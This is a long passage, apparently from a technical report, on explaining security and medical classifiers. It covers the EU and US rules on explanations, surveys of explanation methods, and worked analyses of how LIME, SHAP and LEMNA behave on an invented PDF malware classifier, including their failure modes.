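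The guidance is not binding. The FDA revised it on 6 January and replaced that version on 29 January. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA made the first revision without public comment, and that the agency's commissioner presented it as a way to cut unnecessary regulation.

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends telling clinicians what the software is for, which inputs it needs, and how it works, in plain language. It also recommends describing the data the software relies on and how it performed in clinical studies, so clinicians can judge whether it suits their patients. The software should show relevant details for each patient and flag missing or unexpected data. The FDA warns against information overload and advises putting the most useful information first.

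In one of its examples, software uses the age and daily step count of a patient with chronic lung disease to suggest follow-up options. The software shows the doctor both inputs, a plain summary of how the algorithm uses them, the patient's activity beside that of similar patients, and any problems such as days without step data. The doctor can compare this information with their own knowledge of the patient, which they could not do with just a pair of weights for age and steps.

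No explanation is enough to exempt software from FDA oversight if the decision it supports is urgent. The FDA reasons that a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, and that people are more likely to over-rely on automated advice under time pressure. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) criticises the January revision for leaving "time critical" undefined. In the FDA's examples, software that predicts a patient's future risk of a cardiovascular event may avoid oversight, but software that predicts the risk for the next 24 hours does not. The same reasoning would count against many explanations in a SOC, where a triage analyst may have only minutes for an alert.

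Software that fails a criterion can still be sold, but as a regulated device. The American rule therefore gives developers a reason to explain simple tools that might avoid regulation, but not software that reads scans, which fails the first criterion with or without an explanation.

### Would a list of feature weights be enough?

**The bank customer** may have a right to an explanation under the GDPR even though the AI Act exempts the fraud model. This depends on whether the block was fully automated and affected her significantly. A significant effect is easier to argue for a frozen account than for one declined payment. The bank cannot necessarily avoid the duty to explain by buying its scores from another company. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes a 2023 ruling, *SCHUFA*, in which the CJEU treated a credit score as an automated decision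 if another company "draws strongly" on it to decide on a contract. The GDPR right may not apply if a bank employee properly assesses the case before blocking the account, and Article 86 of the AI Act does not give the customer a right to an explanation either.

Suppose she does have the right to an explanation, and the model blocked her transfer mainly because it was her first foreign transfer and she made it from a new phone. A table of 200 weights would be much like the formula the CJEU rejected. A short list with "new phone: +0.4" and "foreign transfer: +0.3" is better, but she could not learn from it whether either factor alone would have been enough to block the transfer. "The transfer would have gone through from your usual phone" comes closer to the CJEU's example. But the judgment requires the logic "actually applied", so even a clear explanation would fall short if it were not faithful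 to the model that blocked her transfer.

When a customer's security filter quarantines a supplier's order form, the law usually does not require an explanation. The AI Act's explanation rules do not normally apply to the filter. The GDPR protects people, so a supplier that is a company has no right of access, and a verdict on an order form rarely affects any individual significantly. This could change if the detection automatically locked an employee out of work or led to disciplinary action. Otherwise, a supplier that wants an explanation must rely on its contract or the customer's goodwill.

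**The flagged scan.** In the EU, a list of weights or a highlighted region could be part of what the provider gives the hospital under Article 13, but it could not replace the information about accuracy and known risks, or a way for a radiologist to override the result. The patient cannot use Article 86, and has the GDPR right only if the decision is in effect automated. In the United States, weights would not exempt software that reads scans from device regulation. They could help exempt a tool that estimated risk from laboratory results in the patient's record, by showing how the software applied its logic to that patient. The doctor would still need to know where the training data came from and how well the tool had worked on similar patients.

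## What surveys of explanation methods have found

Laws that require explanations do not name a method for producing them, so developers have to choose from many. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) found 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Many surveys sort these methods into types. A few also count how often researchers used each kind of test to evaluate them, including tests with people.

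### How the general surveys sort methods

Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018), sort methods by the problem they solve. A developer can explain a whole model by fitting a simpler one that imitates it, explain a single outcome, or inspect one property of the model, such as how the score changes as files get larger. A developer can also train a transparent model in the first place. The invented three-feature PDF classifier is transparent because its formula is short enough to read.

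Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2023), in *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), took a scheme from Adadi and Berrada's *Peeking Inside the Black-Box* and adapted it for security. The scheme separates interpretable models from post-hoc explanations, local explanations from global ones, and methods that work on any model from those that work on only one kind. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, make the audience central to their definition of explainability and propose a separate taxonomy for deep learning.

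Scope, access and form of output distinguish most explanation methods. Scope is whether a method explains a single prediction (local) or the whole model (global). Nauta and colleagues found that most methods are local. Access is what the method needs from the model. A model-agnostic method uses only the scores the model returns for submitted inputs, so it works on any classifier. A model-specific method uses the model's internals, such as the weights of a neural network. A SOC that buys its detector may not have access to these.

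Nauta and colleagues group explanations by form of output into 14 categories, including rules, plots, text and heatmaps (coloured overlays). The most common is feature importance, also called feature attribution. Counterfactuals answer a different question but still take one of the listed forms, so they have no category of their own.

| Method | Scope | Access needed | Form of output |
|---|---|---|---|
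| LIME: fits a simple model around one input | Local | Inputs and scores | Feature weights |
| LEMNA: a variant of LIME for security | Local | Inputs and scores | Feature weights |
| SHAP: divides the score among the features | Local, or global when combined over many files | Inputs and scores; some faster versions read the model | Feature weights |
| Anchors: finds conditions that are enough for the decision | Local | Inputs and scores | A rule |
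| Gradient methods: trace the score back through a neural network | Local | Internals | Feature weights or a heatmap |
| GNNExplainer: for neural networks that take graphs as input | Local | Internals | The part of the graph that mattered |
| Permutation importance: shuffles a feature and measures the lost accuracy | Global | Inputs, scores and correct labels | A ranking of features |
| Partial dependence: varies one feature and averages the scores | Global | Inputs and scores | A plot |
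| Surrogate model: imitates the classifier | Usually global | Inputs and scores | A small tree or rule list |
| Counterfactual: finds a small change that alters the decision | Local | Often only inputs and scores | A changed input |
| Similar cases: finds past items like this one | Local | Past items, sometimes internals too | Examples |
| Interpretable model | Both | The model itself | A tree, rules or a formula |

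The surveys disagree about which models count as interpretable. Duque Anton, Schneider and Schotten (2022), in *On Explainability in AI-Solutions*, write that random forests, which combine many decision trees, give a good global understanding because they report how relevant each feature is. Nadeem and colleagues class them as black boxes. That label suits an analyst better, because a ranking of features doesn't show why the forest flagged a particular file. Nadeem and colleagues also found security papers that called a method interpretable when it was a post-hoc explanation of a black box, and others that made a readable model unreadable by replacing its feature names with numbers.

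### What the security surveys found

For their review, Nadeem and colleagues searched scientific databases and the proceedings of leading security conferences, mainly for work published since 2014. At least two researchers examined each of more than 300 papers, and the team chose 75 to represent the different problem areas. Their percentages describe these 75 papers, and another team's selection might have produced somewhat different percentages.

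They distinguish three stakeholders. Users work with a finished classifier, designers build and check it, and adversaries attack it. Between them, these groups use explanations for four objectives:

- helping users make decisions, the aim of 58% of the work;
- helping designers check the model, for example for shortcuts (features that predict the label in the training data but have nothing to do with the real task);
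- helping designers check that the explanations themselves are correct and hard to manipulate;
- helping adversaries plan attacks.

The two objectives for designers together account for only 22.3%. Nadeem and colleagues also give good reasons to count adversaries as stakeholders. In one study they describe, attackers used SHAP to decide which features to tamper with in a malware detector's training data. Their attack succeeded up to three times as often as a simpler attack without explanations.

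Nadeem and colleagues conclude that many applications are designed with little understanding of how they would fit into analysts' work. Only 14% of the work they reviewed includes a user study, with a median of eight participants. In 17 cases the researchers did not specify who the explanation was for, and in six they treated the designer and the user as the same person. Designers who ran no user study may still have consulted analysts informally, but some of the tools do look hard to use during a shift. One let malware analysts explore the paths through about 100 decision trees at once. Even a simple tool, which plotted errors and listed the strangest events, could take analysts a full day to get used to.

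How analysts can use a classifier may depend as much on their contracts as on its design. Some contracts require analysts to review every alert, so these analysts cannot let a black box discard any. Explanations could still help them group alerts and justify the order in which they review them.

Li and Gadyatskaya (2024) write in *Position* that they knew of no systematic user studies of explainable malware detection. The only expert evaluation they found, by Bhusal and colleagues, involved one expert. They also describe a difficulty in comparing explanations with experts' opinions. A method might give an Android app's permission to send text messages a weight of 0.8 and its internet connection 0.2, whereas an analyst usually marks a feature as either important or not. Comparing the two requires choosing a cut-off for importance, and a weight of 0.6 could fall on either side.

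More recent surveys show that little of the research reaches a working SOC. Raff and colleagues see great value in explanations that shorten the time an analyst needs to confirm an alert, but measuring that time requires analysts and real alerts. In their May 2026 survey of AI for screening alerts, Ndichu and colleagues found those conditions in only nine of 87 core studies, even counting studies that merely used real SOC data. Four of the nine were their own, although these were graded by co-authors who had not worked on them. Only one of the 87 studies tested a method in more than one environment. In 55, the system screened alerts by itself, so an analyst would not have read an explanation before it acted. The survey covers all AI for alert screening and discusses explanations only briefly, so its findings are more about testing in general than about any explanation method.

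Healthcare has more user studies, and *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) covers only these. It argues that researchers cannot judge an explanation only against a dataset of correct answers, because its success also depends on the user and the context. However, *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) reports that there is still no comprehensive synthesis of user studies across interactive systems.

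### How often researchers test explanations

Nauta and colleagues surveyed 312 papers and found that a third offered only "anecdotal evidence", their term for a few examples that look right. Another 58% measured some property of the explanations, and 22% included a user study, with some papers doing both. Of the papers with user studies, 23% tested the method with experts in the relevant field, which is about 16 papers, or 5% of the total.

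Example explanations can look right but misdescribe the classifier. If an explanation highlights the JavaScript in a malicious PDF, an analyst will probably find it convincing, even if the classifier actually relied on the file's size. A strange explanation can also be an accurate description of a badly trained classifier. Many measurements have the same weakness as examples because they depend on whether an explanation looks right. Coherence, one of the most commonly measured of the twelve properties on Nauta and colleagues' list, is how well an explanation agrees with what people already believe. Most papers that measured anything covered only one or two of the twelve properties.

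User studies have limits too. Some researchers quoted in the review argue that they penalise methods that describe the model more accurately, because people prefer simple explanations that match their expectations. Researchers can measure fidelity better without users, but they need users to find out whether an explanation is understandable and helps people decide. Between 2016 and 2020, the share of papers with measurements rose slightly, while the share with user studies stayed at around 20%.

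In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) report a much lower figure, 0.7%. Of 18,254 papers on explainable AI in the research database Scopus, they identified 128 that had tested an explanation on people. To find these, they selected the 253 papers whose title or abstract contained a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback", removed 16 as off topic, and read the rest.

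| Survey | Papers | Method of counting | Tested with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 that introduced a method, 2014–2020 | Reading the papers | 22% |
| Nadeem and colleagues | 75 on security, mostly since 2014 | Reading the papers | 14% |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 on explainable AI | Keyword search, then reading 237 | 0.7% |

The 0.7% is almost certainly too low. The search missed papers that described a test only in the main text, and its list of phrases did not include "user study". Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise the figure only to 7%. That is still far below Nauta and colleagues' 22%, but Suh and colleagues searched Scopus, which covers far more than the papers Nauta and colleagues counted, those introducing a method at leading conferences. For new methods, about one in five is the better estimate.

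Suh and colleagues' findings from reading the papers are more reliable. Of the 237 papers whose abstracts suggested an evaluation with people, 109 did not include one. Of the other 128, 13 did not report the number of participants, and many recruited students. Some asked participants only whether they thought the method was explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously worse alternative.

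### Few surveys rerun the methods

Counting tests does not show how well the methods performed. For results, surveys mostly repeat what each method's inventors reported. Ndichu and colleagues found very few negative results in their field and warn readers to treat the published figures as upper bounds, because most come from test data simpler than the data in a real SOC. Some surveys also draw on other surveys. Duque Anton and colleagues' survey largely covers other surveys, and the literature search for *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, included queries for surveys and reviews. A claim can therefore appear in several surveys without anyone having checked it again.

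*Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) is unusual in combining a survey with a benchmark. Nadeem and colleagues also ran a small test, in which they trained a classifier to detect infected computers from records of network connections and explained 140 of its decisions with both LIME and SHAP. The disagreement rate between the two methods' top three features was 25.5%. For one harmless connection that the classifier had flagged, SHAP gave a lot of weight to the connection's state, while LIME gave it very little. The test covers only one classifier and does not establish which method was right, but it shows that the choice of method can change the explanation an analyst sees.

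### Choosing a method for a triage analyst

People who notice such disagreements often just use their favourite method, according to a user study by Krishna and colleagues that Li and Gadyatskaya cite. Several frameworks offer a more systematic way to choose. *How to choose an Explainability Method?* (Vermeire, Laugel and colleagues, 2021) proposes an "ID card" for each method, listing properties such as scope, fidelity, speed and stability. A second card, filled in with the help of a questionnaire, records what a particular person needs. An expert then compares the two cards.

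In *Bridging the Explanation Gap in AI Security*, Lukás and García (2024) define typical tasks for people in network security, including an attacker's task of stealing a model, and use five evaluation techniques to find the best explanation method for each. They compare their choices with those of an automated selection tool and with random selection, and judge their approach well grounded. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* focuses on what analysts see on the screen, and matches written reasons, displays of confidence and counterfactuals to their needs.

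Vermeire and colleagues' questionnaire is detailed enough to try out. The answers below are for a hypothetical tier 1 analyst with an alert about a PDF, and they draw on the interviews and the SOC trial described earlier.

| Question | Analyst's answer | What the method needs |
|---|---|---|
| General insight or a specific case? | This alert | Local scope |
| Do the features make sense? | "Contains JavaScript" does, the frequency of one byte value does not | Features grouped or translated into familiar terms |
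| May the explanation be approximate? | Only slightly, because a wrong one could lead to a missed attack | High fidelity |
| How much time is there? | 8 to 20 minutes for the whole ticket | Fast results, a line or two long |
| Are comparable cases useful? | Yes, recent ones from the same organisation | Access to past alerts, but not to other customers' data |
| Should similar files get similar explanations? | Yes, or the analyst will wonder what changed | Little variation between similar files |
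| What is the explanation for? | Deciding whether to dismiss the alert or pass it up | No matching property |

These answers rule out purely global methods, such as permutation importance and most surrogate models. They favour a short feature attribution in plain words and a few similar past alerts. The attribution could come from a version of SHAP designed for trees if the classifier is made of decision trees, or from a gradient method if it is a neural network.

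The questionnaire cannot narrow the choice much further. To choose between two attribution methods, the SOC would need ID cards that list each method's fidelity and stability, measured on a classifier like its own. Vermeire and colleagues left the task of filling in cards for common methods to later work. They also acknowledge that there is no clear mapping from people's needs to the properties of methods, so an expert has to match needs to properties in each case.

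The last row of the table is a bigger problem for the analyst. All of the questionnaire's detailed questions about individual cases concern the model (which features contributed, what would change the decision, and which other cases are comparable), and none concerns whether the PDF is dangerous.

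## Explaining a decision by altering its input

SOC staff who see only a detector's scores can still find out which features affect a file's score by changing some of them and running the detector on the altered copy. LIME, SHAP and LEMNA do this hundreds of times, fit a simple model to the scores, and present that model's weights as the explanation.

Occlusion is simpler and doesn't require fitting a model. It replaces a feature with a baseline value and measures how much the output changes, as Bhusal, Shin and colleagues (2023) describe in *SoK: Modeling Explainability in Security Analytics*. In the invented PDF classifier, with score 0.1 + 0.3J + 0.1A + 0.4JA − 0.05N, occlusion gives the flagged file's JavaScript (J) 0.70, its opening action (A) 0.50 and its author name (N) −0.05, counting the 0.4 for the combination JA twice. Occlusion can also undercount. If either of two features is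 enough for the full score, removing one changes nothing, so both get zero. Warnecke and colleagues left a close relative of occlusion out of their tests. On yes/no features, it scores a feature 1 if flipping it changes the label and 0 otherwise, and many features get a meaningless 0.

### LIME: a straight line near one file

LIME switches off random combinations of features. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set out the procedure:

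1. Describe the file as a list of components a person can understand, each marked 1 for present.
2. Make altered copies by setting a random selection of the 1s to 0.
3. Score every copy with the classifier.
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
5. Fit a linear model to the scores and report its weights.

In step 5, LIME looks for the linear model g that makes this sum as small as possible:

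Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here x is the original file, z is an altered copy, z′ is the copy's list of 0s and 1s, and f(z) is the classifier's score for the copy. D measures a copy's distance from the original, and the width σ sets how quickly the copy's weight falls as that distance grows. The full method adds a penalty for complexity. In practice, the user chooses a maximum number of features, and LIME selects that many and then fits their weights by least squares.

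The PDF classifier is small enough that the weights can be calculated by hand. Suppose each copy keeps each feature independently with probability p, and there are enough copies that sampling error is negligible. A linear model has no term for the combination JA, so it must spread the 0.4 over J and A. JavaScript always adds 0.3 to a copy's score, and it adds another 0.4 if the copy still has its opening action, as a fraction p of copies do. JavaScript's weight is therefore 0.3 + 0.4p. Likewise, the opening action's weight is 0.1 + 0.4p.

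| Chance of keeping a feature (p) | Weight of J | Weight of A | Weight of N | Linear model's score for the file (true score 0.85) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.05 | 0.625 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.05 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.05 | 0.825 |
| close to 1 | 0.70 | 0.50 | −0.05 | 0.85 |

Every row is a correct fit to the same classifier at the same file, and the rows differ only in the neighbourhood used. When p is close to 1, nearly all copies resemble the original and the weights match those from occlusion.

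Ribeiro and colleagues sample slightly differently, first drawing the number of features to keep, but σ plays the same part as p. If the copies keep each feature with probability 0.5 and D is straight-line distance, weighting them with π has the same effect as changing p to 1 / (1 + exp(−1/σ²)). A width σ of about 0.95 corresponds to p = 0.75. The classifier doesn't determine the right width, so someone has to choose it, and the analyst who reads "JavaScript: 0.6" will normally not know what width they chose.

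The last column shows that the linear model can also get the file's own score wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the classifier is highly non-linear even close to the input. They suggest measuring the error on the copies and showing it to the user, which would be a useful addition to an alert. They also note that the components in step 1 limit what LIME can find. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no list of present and absent image patches can explain why. A list of the suspicious strings in a PDF also would not explain a classifier that relied on the file's size.

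### SHAP: dividing the score among the features

SHAP uses a method from game theory that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, apply it with features as the players and the classifier's score as the payout.

We can measure each feature's contribution by adding the features to an empty file one at a time, recording how much each changes the score, and averaging over every possible order. JavaScript raises the score by 0.3 when added before the opening action and by 0.7 when added after it. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so JavaScript gets 0.5. The opening action raises the score by 0.1 when added before JavaScript and by 0.5 when added after it, so it gets 0.3. The author name always subtracts 0.05. The three values sum to 0.75, the difference between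 the file's score of 0.85 and the empty file's 0.1. The 0.4 for the combination now counts once, split equally between JavaScript and the opening action.

For M features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the score when only those features are present. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

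Three features have eight subsets, but the 135 features of the PDF classifier that Warnecke and colleagues tested have about 4 × 10⁴⁰. Lundberg and Lee's solution, Kernel SHAP, estimates the values from a sample. They showed that LIME's regression produces Shapley values if it drops the complexity penalty and weights each copy by

π(z′) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, s) · s · (M − s) ]

where s is the number of features the copy keeps and C(M, s) is the number of different copies that keep s features. The weight is infinite for the empty file and the complete one, which forces the linear model to match both scores exactly. With three features, the other six copies each have a weight of 1/3, and the fit returns 0.5, 0.3 and −0.05 as before. With four features, copies that keep one or three weigh 1/4 and those that keep two weigh 1/8. A copy with almost everything removed therefore counts as much as one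 that is almost intact. LIME would normally give it much less weight.

The formula does not specify what should replace a missing feature. The calculation above compared the file with an empty one. Suppose the SOC instead compares it with an ordinary LibreOffice document that scores 0.15 and has an opening action and an author name but no JavaScript. The two files differ only in the JavaScript, so J gets the whole 0.70 and A gets nothing. This is also an exact Shapley explanation. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that every attribution method depends on such assumptions, and they want studies to report the reference along with the result. The second comparison is probably more informative for an analyst who sees harmless LibreOffice files all day.

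### LEMNA: several lines and grouped features

LIME assumes that the classifier behaves roughly linearly near the input and that features act independently. *LEMNA* (Guo, Mu and colleagues, 2018) argues that both assumptions often fail in security. One of the paper's classifiers finds where functions begin in program code. In the byte sequence 90 90 90 90 83 ec 4c, a function begins at 83, and the paper's method marks the 90 just before it as the main reason for the classifier's decision. That byte is informative because of its position, so an explanation that treats each byte separately can easily miss the pattern.

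LEMNA makes its copies as LIME does, by switching off random features, but fits a mixture of K linear models:

y = Σₖ πₖ (βₖ · x + εₖ), subject to Σⱼ |βₖⱼ − βₖ,ⱼ₋₁| ≤ S for each k

In this formula, πₖ is the share of linear model k in the mixture, βₖ is its list of feature weights, and εₖ is random error. The condition on the right, the fused lasso, limits the total difference between the weights of neighbouring features. A small S gives neighbours nearly equal weights, so they appear in the explanation as a group. In a product review, LEMNA can highlight "not worth the price", where a method that treats words separately might highlight only "not".

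Because no formula gives the best mixture directly, LEMNA starts from a guess and improves it. It assigns each copy to one of the linear models, then refits every model to its own copies under the fused-lasso condition, and repeats these two steps until little changes. The explanation is the weights of the linear model that best matches the classifier near the input.

Two linear models, each with its own constant, can exactly reproduce the PDF classifier's scores for all eight possible files. Files with an opening action score 0.2 + 0.7J − 0.05N, and files without one score 0.1 + 0.3J − 0.05N. The flagged file has an opening action, so its explanation would give JavaScript a weight of 0.7 and omit the opening action, whose effect is included in the constant. Splitting the files by JavaScript instead fits the scores just as well, but the explanation would then give the opening action a weight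 of 0.5 and omit JavaScript. A mixture of linear models can therefore match every score and still leave out one of the two main features behind a decision.

Guo and colleagues used 500 copies and six linear models for both applications. They set S to 0.0001 for program code and to 10,000 for PDFs, whose features they considered relatively independent. A limit of 10,000 is so loose that the fused lasso has almost no effect. That is sensible, because the order of features in a PDF table is arbitrary, but it also means LEMNA's grouping brings little benefit for PDFs.

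### Copies of files that could not exist

All three methods edit a row of numbers, and the new row may not describe a possible file. One feature of the PDF classifier that Warnecke and colleagues tested is the average position of the document's pages. All of their PDFs, malicious and benign, had this feature, so a copy with it switched off represents a PDF with no pages. Their Android features include the entry that puts an app in the phone's launcher, the permission to use the internet, and the web addresses in the code. Switching these at random produces apps that nobody could open from the launcher and apps that contact a website without permission to go online.

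The classifier still returns a score for these copies, but its training data contained nothing like them. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) makes the same point about software that chooses actions, where a change in behaviour has no clear interpretation if the altered input matches no valid situation. The explanation may then depend on how the classifier scores meaningless inputs.

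One remedy is to fill in the missing features only from real files that share the features still present. Researchers call this the conditional version of the Shapley value, and they call the version that mixes features freely the interventional version. Suppose half of a company's PDFs have both JavaScript and an opening action, the other half have neither, and the author name doesn't affect the score. The average score is 0.5, and a file with both features scores 0.9. The interventional version divides the difference of 0.4 into 0.25 for JavaScript and 0.15 for the action, but to do so it has to score files that have only one of the two features, and the company never sees such files. In the conditional version, each feature gets 0.2 because either one implies the other.

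Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version, then assumed that features are independent to make it practical to calculate. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) explains that the conditional version also requires modeling how the features depend on each other. Doing this for the 2,568 numbers that describe a Windows program in *EMBER2024* could be harder than training the classifier. The conditional version can also credit a feature the classifier ignores. For example, if the name of the program that made a PDF predicts whether the file has an opening action, the name can receive part of the action's credit. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that only the interventional version guarantees zero credit for a feature that never changes the output.

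*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that neither version is right in general and that the choice should depend on the purpose. A developer who wants to know which features the classifier actually uses needs the interventional version, even though it creates impossible copies. According to *Rational Shapley Values* (2021), impossible copies may not matter much if the aim is to map where the model changes its decision. This argument partly holds in security, because attackers deliberately build strange files. But attackers need files that work, and switching features at random can produce files that don't.

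Neither random nor conditional replacement of words ensures a sensible ranking of their influence. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) tested a language classifier on the review "plot is fun but confusing", which the classifier labelled negative. In the ranking that the paper treats as faithful, "confusing" contributed most to the negative label and "fun" least. Both methods ranked "fun" among the two most influential words, and both could misplace "plot" and "but".

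Dependence between features can distort an explanation even when every altered copy of the input is realistic. The PDF classifier has two features, count_js and count_javascript, that both count JavaScript elements. If the explanation splits the credit between them, each can look less important than JavaScript is, and a short list of top features may rank JavaScript too low. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) reports a related problem, in which the way a developer encodes a feature such as age changes its apparent importance.

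### Random sampling and its cost

Warnecke and colleagues used 500 altered copies for each LIME and LEMNA explanation. For a PDF with 135 features, this is a tiny sample of the possible copies, and another run draws different ones. An analyst who requests the same explanation twice may get different top features, as Warnecke and colleagues found with all three methods. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook several sources of uncertainty in fitting LIME.

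Program code is much harder, because 500 scores cannot determine the 500,000 or more weights that the regression needs for the largest Android apps. The fit then depends heavily on its penalty terms and on which copies the sampler drew. More copies would help, but the classifier must score each one, and the regression slows down as features are added. For the largest app, LEMNA took about an hour. Extra copies would not reduce the effect of the choice of σ or reference file, because that effect is not a sampling error.

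### When SHAP returns only zeros

The most serious failure that Warnecke and colleagues found affects explanations of harmless items. They trained a neural network called Drebin+ to detect Android malware from features such as permissions, hardware requirements and web addresses. For one benign app, a method that uses the network's internals plausibly attributed the decision to the touchscreen, the launcher entry and the internet permission, while SHAP gave every feature a relevance of exactly zero.

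This can also happen with the invented PDF classifier. A harmless file with an opening action and an author name but no JavaScript scores 0.15, and copies with one or both features removed score 0.05, 0.10 or 0.20. All four scores are below the threshold of 0.5, so the classifier labels every version "harmless". A linear model fitted to these identical labels has feature weights of zero.

Fitting the scores instead of the labels would help here, because the scores still vary, and the opening action would get 0.1. But a neural network's score for a clearly harmless app may hardly vary. Even when scores vary, the explanation omits the main reason the PDF passed, which is that it contains no JavaScript. LIME's copies only remove features, so it cannot give weight to a missing one, and Lundberg and Lee require SHAP to give zero to any feature missing from the input. Using a different reference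 can fix this. The harmless PDF differs from the flagged file, which scores 0.85, only in its lack of JavaScript, so that absence gets −0.70.

Drebin+ has the same imbalance on a larger scale. A few features make an app look malicious, and a great many make it look benign. Switching off features at random soon removes whatever made a malicious app suspicious, but it almost never makes a benign app look like malware.

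Warnecke and colleagues counted how many altered copies of each input the classifier put in the other class. Ideally half would land there, although 5% was enough for a usable explanation in some cases. Only 31% of the benign apps reached 5% (24.2% according to a table in the appendix), compared with 97.1% of the malicious apps. Since most of the dataset is benign, about two thirds of all its apps fell short. For PDFs the share was 14.2%, and for a detector of vulnerable source code it was 7.1%. Explanations are likely to fail for inputs that fell short, but these figures don't measure how many explanations were actually blank.

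Empty explanations do limited harm in ordinary triage, because alerts come from items that the classifier labelled malicious. They are a bigger problem for a developer who wants to know why the detector missed a piece of malware, because the detector labelled that file benign and its explanation may be empty. Warnecke and colleagues advise against using these methods in security unless something else can make up for the missing explanations.

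### Is a Shapley value the right measure of importance?

There is also a more basic dispute about what SHAP calculates, which better sampling would not settle. Lundberg and Lee justify SHAP with a theorem that only Shapley values satisfy three properties. The values must add up to the score, features missing from the input must get zero, and a feature's value must not fall if the classifier changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, gives a full proof and shows by counterexample that these three properties are not enough. The theorem also needs symmetry, meaning that two features with identical contributions get identical values. Lundberg and Lee had called this property redundant. The correction does not change SHAP's formula, because Shapley values are symmetric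 anyway.

A theorem about fair division does not establish that the result measures importance. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a model with two yes/no features that makes the difference clear:

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, feature 1 is present, so the output is 1 whatever feature 2 is. Yet SHAP gives feature 1 a value of 0 and feature 2 a value of 0.25. If feature 1 is added first, it raises the expected output from 0.75, the average of the four outputs, to 1. If feature 2 is added first, it raises the expected output to 1.25, and feature 1 then lowers it to 1. Feature 1's two contributions, +0.25 and −0.25, cancel. *Null importance* (2026) makes the general point that a Shapley value of zero can hide contributions that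 cancel, and that its meaning depends entirely on how v(S) is defined.

*The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the problem to the choice of v(S) rather than to Shapley values as such. Létoffé and colleagues propose setting v(S) to 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the decision, and to 0 otherwise. For the flagged PDF, JavaScript and the opening action would get 0.5 each and the author name 0, which matches the classifier's rule of flagging a file exactly when both JavaScript and the opening action are present. Checking such a guarantee is slow for complex models, so their tool, nuSHAP, checks it only on a sample.

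The paper compares the feature rankings from SHAP and nuSHAP on eleven datasets, using a measure that runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical rankings. The average was 0.84 on a small dataset of flowers, about 0.4 on one of spam emails, and 0 on images of handwritten digits. The paper's conclusion that the two rankings are essentially uncorrelated is therefore too strong for some of the datasets. A low score counts against SHAP only if nuSHAP's definition of importance is the right one.

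In *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) answered the objection that the counterexamples are artificial by constructing more of them, including yes/no classifiers and models whose output changes smoothly. These prove that the problem affects more than one kind of model, but because they are also constructed, they do not show how often SHAP scores would reverse the importance of a trained malware detector's features.

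Another reply is that SHAP and the critics measure different things. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) answers that it is hard to see what else the numbers could mean without misleading people. Shapley values do have a definite meaning, as shares of the difference between a score and a reference. But an analyst who sees a zero beside a feature will surely conclude that the feature did not matter, which is false in the table above.

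In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) study what people can infer from feature attribution values, which avoids the argument over definitions. They prove that, for reasonably flexible models such as neural networks, SHAP and similar methods can do no better than random guessing at predicting how the model behaves when an input changes. They recommend deciding on the exact question and then running the model repeatedly to answer it.

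The flagged PDF shows why. Suppose the supplier asks whether the form would get through without its opening action. The action's Shapley value is 0.3, and subtracting it from the form's score of 0.85 leaves 0.55, which suggests that the filter would still block the form. But scoring a copy without the action, which takes one call to the classifier, gives 0.35. That is well below the threshold, so the filter would let the copy through.

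## Explaining a neural network from its gradients

LIME, SHAP and LEMNA need hundreds of altered copies of an input because they use only the classifier's scores. The plain gradient, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT require access to the neural network itself, and work backwards from the score, through the layers, to the features. None of these four methods uses random sampling, so repeated runs give the same explanation.

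### The plain gradient

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds them to a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Calculus gives the rate at which the final score f changes with each feature:

rᵢ = ∂f / ∂xᵢ

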